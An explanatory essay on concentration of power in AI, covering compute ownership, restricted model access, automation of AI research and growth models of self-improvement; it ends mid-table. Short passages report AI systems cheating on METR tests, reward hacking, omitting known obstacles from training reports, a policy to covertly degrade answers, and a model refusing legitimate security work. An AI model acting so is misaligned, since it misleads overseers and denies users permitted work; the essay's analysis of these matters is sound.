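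ASML sold 300 new lithography machines in 2025, down from 380 the year before, although it reported that its total sales rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion. China received a third of the machines, more than any other country, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. South Korea received 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%. But the Dutch government, under American pressure, does not let ASML sell China EUV machines, the ones it most needs. Chinese chipmakers buy older models instead, so China's share of the machines overstates how well equipped they are.

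In a chain like this, several organisations can stop production, but none can carry it out alone. TSMC can't make a lithography machine, and neither ASML nor Zeiss can make a processor. A government with authority over any one of them can also stop production. But a company that stopped production would lose its best customers and give them a reason to pay for an alternative. China is already spending heavily to develop its own lithography machines.

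### Many contributors, few who can do any one step

So far, fewer organisations have come to control advanced technology even as more people have worked on it. Inventors work in larger teams than they used to, chip companies spend many times more on research, and ASML buys from thousands of suppliers. Each contributor knows a smaller part of the whole. Meanwhile, fewer companies can do a particular step, with only one able to make EUV machines, and fewer organisations decide what the industry makes and for whom.

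Automation could also reduce the number of contributors. Jones's argument depends on knowledge moving slowly from one person to another, but developers can copy a trained AI model, with everything it has learned, in minutes. If agents could do the specialists' work, a company could have the knowledge of a large team without employing one.

Automation would affect the other pressures differently. A model that learned from text doesn't necessarily have know-how that nobody wrote down, though an agent could build up its own by practising. This should be easier in software, where a trial takes seconds and leaves a complete record, than in a chip factory, where a batch of wafers takes months. Fixed costs might well rise, since a company that replaces engineers with agents saves on salaries but pays for more compute. Agents would do little to reduce dependence on single suppliers unless they could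 help someone else develop an EUV machine. So automation would mainly reduce the number of contributors. That would matter because people whose work a project needs can refuse to do it, which limits what a small group can do with the ability to develop advanced technology.

### How concentrated is frontier AI?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them, is a good place to look for this pattern. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of the top developers each had in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. All five are American companies, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

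| Developer | Estimated compute (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A company with one million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The ranges are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for things like choosing advertisements. Epoch also notes that having the most compute doesn't mean having the best model. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, train large models too. In a chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to August 2026 and attributes nearly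 all estimated compute for training frontier models to the United States and China.

Perhaps a dozen companies can train an AI model near the frontier, and fewer can train one at the frontier. This affects who gets to decide how the technology develops.

**Staff.** Contributors are harder to count. None of the five regularly reports how many people work on its models, and figures for total staff include sales and legal teams. Author lists give a rough idea. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000. Companies differ in whom they credit, and Google seems to credit generously, so these lists don't show that the work takes a hundred times as many people. Still, they are consistent with what Jones found for patents. They also leave out most contributors, such as the people who make the chips or rate the models' answers.

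OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Most of this is rent, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The companies that own the data centres do the capital spending. Epoch AI expected capital spending across the whole AI industry to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output.

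Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data don't cover every owner. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These owners also influence who can develop AI, because a developer that rents chips depends on their owner, which may be a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI), which trains rival models.

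OpenAI had around 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably don't yet use half, according to Epoch. The rest goes to smaller developers and to video generators, recommendation systems and scientific models. This is the best evidence in the figures against the idea that a few companies have already taken over the field.

But the leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch calculates that if those growth rates continued, two companies that together had 20% of the total would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch presents this as a naive illustration of how quickly concentration could increase rather than a forecast. It points out that the leaders would then run out of compute to take from others, and that growth at the same pace would require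 the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. This seems unlikely unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

### Who gets the restricted capabilities

Companies also decide who may use what they have made. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers in September 2026 but kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI put tighter restrictions on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the news site Infobae reported. As a result, the version most customers get refuses more requests, which OpenAI admits hinders some legitimate security work.

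People who defend computer systems can apply for wider access to OpenAI's models through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for security. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, only a smaller group approved for Red could use it with fewer refusals. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly and shared it only with partners, but at least a few unauthorised parties got access anyway, according to a copy of a report in The Verge.

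Governments have started to help decide who can use advanced AI models. At the American government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company didn't name the organisations, called the step temporary and said it didn't want this kind of control to become normal.

Restricted access to a model affects only who makes decisions about it. It doesn't change how many people worked on the model or understand it, but it does give a small group an ability that others lack, and a company usually chooses the group's members.

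Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that people have accepted a "permissioned frontier" in the name of safety without examining the assumption behind it. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that could make a model's answers worse, without telling the user, if the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues that aviation and medicine became safer because outsiders could look for mistakes, and that university researchers can no longer do this at the frontier, where a new model costs billions of dollars.

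Outside scrutiny helps, but this is a better argument for letting more researchers study a model than for letting everyone use all its abilities. A security researcher working under a confidential arrangement might find a flaw in a model, and the public could still benefit. The harder problem is that the companies choose the researchers and have some reason to choose friendly ones. Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable money and its own large supply of compute, though he concedes that it could not match the budgets of the biggest companies.

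### How far the frontier spreads

An ability may start with a few companies and soon become common. Open-weight models are the main reason to expect this in AI, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail by counting the months between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this lag averaged about three months. In May 2026 it still described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and thought that demand for them might be surging.

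If open-weight models are only a few months behind the abilities that OpenAI keeps for approved defenders, the restrictions give those defenders time to repair their systems but don't keep the abilities limited to a few people for long. OpenAI seems to agree, because it describes its programme as a response to a narrowing window before such abilities spread. However, test scores may make the lag look shorter than it is, because some developers tune their models to well-known tests and companies can use their best models internally before they release them.

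Open-weight models let more people contribute to the technology and choose what to do with their own copies. But if DeepSeek and the other publishers stopped releasing them, few of the people who adapt the existing models could pay to develop a new one.

Chinese developers also reduce concentration. They answer to a different government from their American competitors, so no single government or group of companies can decide to halt frontier AI. But there are only a few of them, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

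Using a model is also getting cheaper. OpenAI charges software developers $40 for a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 English words) from GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than it charged for GPT-6 Astra. A lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $10. But the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much, so competing with the companies that make AI has not become cheaper.

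The clearest gain in contributors is among people who have never learned to program. A shopkeeper can now describe a stock-tracking program, have an agent write it, try it and ask for changes. Thirty years ago she would have had to hire somebody or buy existing software. She decides what her program does, although she may not understand it well enough to explain why it miscounts her stock. She is also no closer to being able to develop the model that wrote it, and if that model is closed, its owner can raise the price or switch it off.

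## How much of AI development do machines already do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their development work AI does. The figures are large and have risen quickly, but they measure different things, including lines of code, hours of agent activity and the share of work that an agent directs. Outsiders can check few of these figures, and both companies sell the systems they describe.

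Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering from research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. The evidence that machines can do the engineering is strong, but the evidence about research is more limited and mixed.

### Counting code

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines that the company's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic thinks it is probably too low, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include some that no person typed. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts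 and experimental code.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024, which is odd. Yet one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Probably much of the remaining 20% isn't handwritten either, and a line of code represents less work than it used to.

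Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would have been unlikely to assign someone to the problem for that long, so the fixes made its product more reliable but didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

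Anthropic counts a programming session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where nobody knows beforehand what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. However, another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and a mistake that the user hasn't noticed yet looks like a success.

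In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. The line between helping and leading is hard to draw, so the exact percentage probably doesn't mean much, but the rise would be hard to dismiss if the models applied the same standard in both months. Claude could also lead a piece of work without having chosen it.

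### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had one. It used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports some of the figures that OpenAI released with the claim. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours that people worked. As recently as June, the agents had done less work in total than the people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher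 at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to an engineer's salary, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

These figures measure effort, and an agent can spend a day on an approach that an experienced researcher would drop in an hour. They still show that OpenAI's researchers find agents worth running in large numbers. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that researchers had more compute by then, so agents were probably only part of the reason.

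According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The name "intern" seems fair, since an intern who needs help on most half-day assignments can still save a lot of time. But OpenAI chose the definition and decided that it had met it, and whoever makes the tasks "well-defined" still has a good deal of work to do.

### What happens when researchers run an experiment

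In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment to find out whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to finish 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

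An earlier and much larger study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), found a gain among 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those randomly chosen to receive an assistant that suggests code as they type completed about 26% more tasks, though anything from about 6% to 46% would fit the data. Newer employees gained more, which may help explain the difference from METR's result, since METR studied people who already knew their projects extremely well.

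METR repeated its experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both numbers probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so withheld the tasks where it would have helped most.

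Controlled experiments found that AI sped work up or slowed it down by tens of per cent, but Anthropic's staff later reported far larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that programmers overestimate the benefit. The experiments don't refute the poll, because the agents of 2026 can work alone for hours and the tools tested could not, but they are a good reason not to treat the poll as a measurement.

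### Work with a score attached

Machines have made the clearest progress on tasks where someone has fixed the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

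Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the figure of 52 times, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was, and real training code has less room for improvement. Comparing models with people is more meaningful because both start with the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it, on a task that resembles a small part of research.

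Post-training is a larger test, since developers have to do it for every model they release. In a benchmark called PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small model and has to raise its score on some task by training it further. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes one 50-step attempt, in which the agent had to improve Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The agent read the program that would grade the answers, looked through several collections of science and medical questions, and trained a first version, which scored zero on a small trial. The model's answers were in the wrong form, so the agent rewrote its training examples to include brief reasoning, trained again and chose which saved version to submit.

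Researchers spend much of their time on this kind of repair. It takes persistence and a willingness to look at what went wrong, but not a new idea about how models learn. The agent could also discover its mistake within minutes because the trial produced a numerical result.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that an automated system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron model over four rounds and several weeks, with no person in the loop. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public competition and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. Earlier public demonstrations of this kind had used models with around 124 million parameters.

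This is good evidence that a machine can run a whole post-training project and nearly match the best people who entered. But people had chosen the starting model and written the test, and a public leaderboard can overstate the ability of entrants who submit often and adjust to their scores. Nearly matching the best entrants also isn't the same as matching an AI company's own staff, few of whom presumably entered. The system later post-trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. There were no human results at those sizes, so *A-Evolve-Training* claims only that the process ran to the end.

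OpenAI says it has gone further inside the company. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in the summer of 2026, had post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna after receiving fairly loose instructions, which covered training settings, the choice of chips, and starting and checking the run. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might have done such work before. The claim comes from a company presentation, and it is unclear how much of Luna's quality came from Sol's decisions and how much from a recipe that OpenAI's researchers had already worked out.

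### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an agent improves a harness, the software around a model. The authors work at Weco AI, which develops such agents.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve some piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and proposes a change to the research agent's own code. The system then tests the changed agent on a set of tasks and gives it a grade:

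g(a) = (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>) ÷ T

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r is the score of the agent's chosen solution on data the agent never saw. If the grade beats the previous best, the new agent replaces the old one. Hiding this data makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting quirks of the score it can see, and because the budget is fixed, a better grade must come from a better method.

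The researchers ran AIDE² for eight days without intervening. The outer agent proposed 99 changes and the system accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any task in the run. The agent's rate of "reward hacking", or raising the visible score without doing the job better, fell from 55% to 32% on another set of tasks, though nobody had selected for this.

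Comparing eight days with two years isn't quite fair to Weco's staff, impressive as the result is. They had developed the agent in the outer loop, so the machine began with much of their work already done. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four changes. The models also stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the changes and Gemini 3 Flash doing the tasks. AIDE² therefore improved the software around a model, while the harder job of improving the model remained with Anthropic and Google.

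### What OpenAI means by "High"

OpenAI rates its models' abilities in areas where it thinks they could cause severe harm, including AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models in July, said that none of them had reached the level OpenAI calls High. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, gave that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model with the rating that OpenAI released to customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

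OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability in AI self-improvement as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This definition describes help for researchers. A mid-career engineer can build and repair nearly anything, but usually does so to answer someone else's question.

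A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent better than human research scientists. Another would be making an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the site thezvi, quotes the GPT-6.2 report's description of the five tests behind the High rating:

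- Internal Research Debugging: the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause.
- KernelGen 1P: it writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does, with the same output.
- NanoGPT: it reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite: it improves a trained model on a given task within limits on time and compute.
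- MLE-Bench Revised: it trains a model on data from a competition, and its predictions compete with reference solutions.

In each of these tests, somebody has already decided what to improve and how to recognise an improvement. The tests suit the definition of High, because research engineers do this sort of work, but they would be poor evidence for Critical. Using five test scores to estimate the effect of an assistant for every researcher also requires a judgement about how staff use the model. Mowshowitz thinks the tests alone don't give a great picture but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with experience from internal use. He calls the jump on NanoGPT huge and sees it as an illustration of how suddenly AI can become very helpful at a task once it is good enough.

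The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for certifying itself. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only one of the three tracked areas that no outside group had evaluated. The post also argues that nobody could measure whether a model had crossed the Critical threshold, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how many months "several" means. This seems right, and the High threshold is vague too, since there is no agreed way to tell a highly performant assistant from a merely useful one. However, OpenAI's rules require stricter security for a model rated High, so the company has some reason not to award the rating lightly.

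METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On this measure, Anthropic's models went from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR couldn't produce a reliable number for Sol because the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research work, did not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold.

 

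### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has also tested whether agents can run a research project when nobody tells them which experiments to do. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? In experiments on this problem, the stronger model learns from the weaker one's answers, some of which are wrong. The strong model should ideally end up about as good as if it had learned from correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

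share of gap recovered = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers who worked on the problem for about a week recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached about 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

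The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Together they worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. Cheap hours are an advantage of agents, but the result doesn't show that Claude had better ideas per hour than the researchers did.

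People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, which turned an open question into a number the agents could try to raise. The agents' methods also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, so they may have suited the small experiment rather than answered the original question. A researcher with good judgement might have spent some of the 800 hours checking for this.

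Another test measures judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments in records of its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher pursued something that led nowhere for a while. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

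This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly. A much weaker player would often suggest something better than a strong chess player's worst moves. So Anthropic ran the test again on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been good. The judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

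Anthropic selected moments when the researcher went wrong for the 64% figure, which makes the models look better than people, and moments when the researcher did well for the 20% figure, which makes them look much worse. A rough calculation can combine the two. If researchers went wrong at one moment in five, a model that won 64% of those moments and 20% of the others would win about 29% overall. It would win half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments. This is an illustration, because nobody has published how often researchers go wrong, and many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

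The 20% also gives some reassurance that the judge, a copy of Claude, did not simply favour Claude's suggestions, since it would then have favoured them in both sets. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The most informative result is probably the rise from 51% to 64% in five months, because every model was tested on the same moments, though each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

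In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers and had them carry out the whole projects. The papers had not yet been published, so the model could not have learned the answers from its training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

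Two projects are a small sample, and an author may be hard on an answer that differs from their own, but the result still matters because it is so different from the others. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results, the best models succeeded nearly every time by 2026, up from about 20% in 2024. Those models were checking findings that people had already reached, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to reach their own, and the people who knew the subject best did not accept them.

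### Why checking matters so much

Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers suggests that models learn best from their own work when their answers can be checked. A model can produce many answers and train on the good ones. This works for programming and mathematics, where a test or proof checker can identify the good answers. It works less well without such a check, because the model also trains on its wrong answers. Models that grade themselves learn to produce answers that get high grades, even if they are wrong, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

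Models have the same trouble when they revise their work without training. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make a right answer wrong. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved a draft's fluency and style much more than its faithfulness to the original. A reader who saw only the revised translation would probably think it had improved more than it had.

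The survey is limited evidence because three-quarters of its papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test them, and because one person corrected and checked its sorting of them. But its pattern closely matches the company results. Machines do best at making code faster, post-training a model to raise a score, or improving a harness's grade, and they do worst when it is hard to tell whether a result is good.

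### Who does which step

OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, agents took on more work across these phases but rarely did high-level planning. The table uses slightly finer steps and combines evidence from both companies, so its middle column is a judgement rather than a measurement.

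| Step | Who mostly does it | How people are still involved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Machines | They set the task and approve the change |
| Running experiments and finding faults | Machines | They step in when an agent gets stuck |
| Improving code or a model towards a fixed score | Machines | They choose the score |
| Reviewing code | Shared | They read changes after an automatic review |
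| Overseeing training | Shared | They keep responsibility for the run |
| Designing experiments and interpreting results | Shared | They decide which results to believe |
| Choosing research directions | People | They rarely ask agents to do this |
| Deciding to train or release a model | People | They decide, sometimes under government pressure |

Engineers and AI now share the work of code review at Anthropic. Engineers there can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before the company merges it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have let the other two-thirds through.

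Models are also taking on more of the work of training. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, Axios reported. Models can monitor a training run all night and react to a fault in seconds. But people then learn about the run partly from a model's account of it, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

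Anthropic argues that the work humans still do may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly make systems bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI agents do this work well. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes.

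The argument about incremental progress is plausible, but it understates the judgement ordinary work requires. Somebody has to notice that a higher score came from a flaw in the test, or that a promising method will not work on a larger model, as happened in the weak-supervision project. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue, so more of the remaining human effort goes into choosing among them.

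## Could the loop of AI improving AI run and speed up by itself?

People at AI companies still choose the research directions and decide which results to believe. Even if machines took over those steps too, progress might not speed up. It could also speed up while people still did part of the work. Most research on the loop is about whether progress would speed up.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for an extreme mathematical case in which AI capabilities become infinite on a particular date. The nine economists mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it very differently, as two of them explain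 in a note for METR (2026).

### Good's argument

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 is short, and the philosopher Toby Ord quotes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
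4. (Unstated, and the weak premise.) Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the improvements would not shrink or slow down.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that designs better machines than any person can might still be unable to design one better than itself, so the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow might not happen. Even if the machine could improve on itself, the gains might shrink. If the first successor were 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points, however many improvements followed. Or the gains might stay the same size while each took twice as long as the last.

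*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from around 2023, compares AI to a manufacturer that puts its profits into research. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% cheaper. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to earn the money back. Research increases profits, and profits pay for more research, but the gains are too small for the loop to speed up by itself.

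Good could answer that AI systems are different because developers can copy them. A more efficient design might let the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, which no factory process can do. Whether that would be enough depends on how much harder the research gets in the meantime.

### A simple growth model

Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. Let R be research effort. Then A improves at the rate

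dA/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort makes it only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same research effort keeps A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves every time A doubles.

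Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers the chips can run is proportional to A, so A can take the place of R:

dA/dt = A<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup> = A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

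For example, take β = 1 and a first doubling of six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The tenth takes less than two months, and all ten take about 35 months and make the software roughly a thousand times better. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about ten years. Machines do all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

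The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take about 90 months in total. These values are more realistic than those in the faster example, which needs a λ of 1.2, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1.

People's guesses about λ differ widely. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a leading company makes its algorithms about four times as efficient each year. The essay then considers a case where automation gives such a company ten times as many researchers. The yearly gain might be ten times as large, making λ 1. It might only double, making λ about 0.3, or rise by a fifth, making λ less than 0.1. The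 smaller values would make sense if human researchers had already found most of the improvements worth having.

### How large is r?

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort, or the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore calculate r without measuring λ and β separately.

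Figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that r was about 5 for computer chips, since transistor counts doubled about every two years and research effort doubled about every ten. Chip progress still didn't speed up by itself, because people did the research and better chips don't produce more people.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r for AI is about 1, which is the borderline. By one estimate, developers each year needed only a third as much compute as the year before to train a model to the same level, while their staff and supply of chips roughly tripled. Other researchers have estimated the yearly improvement in algorithms differently, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation for each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

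| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
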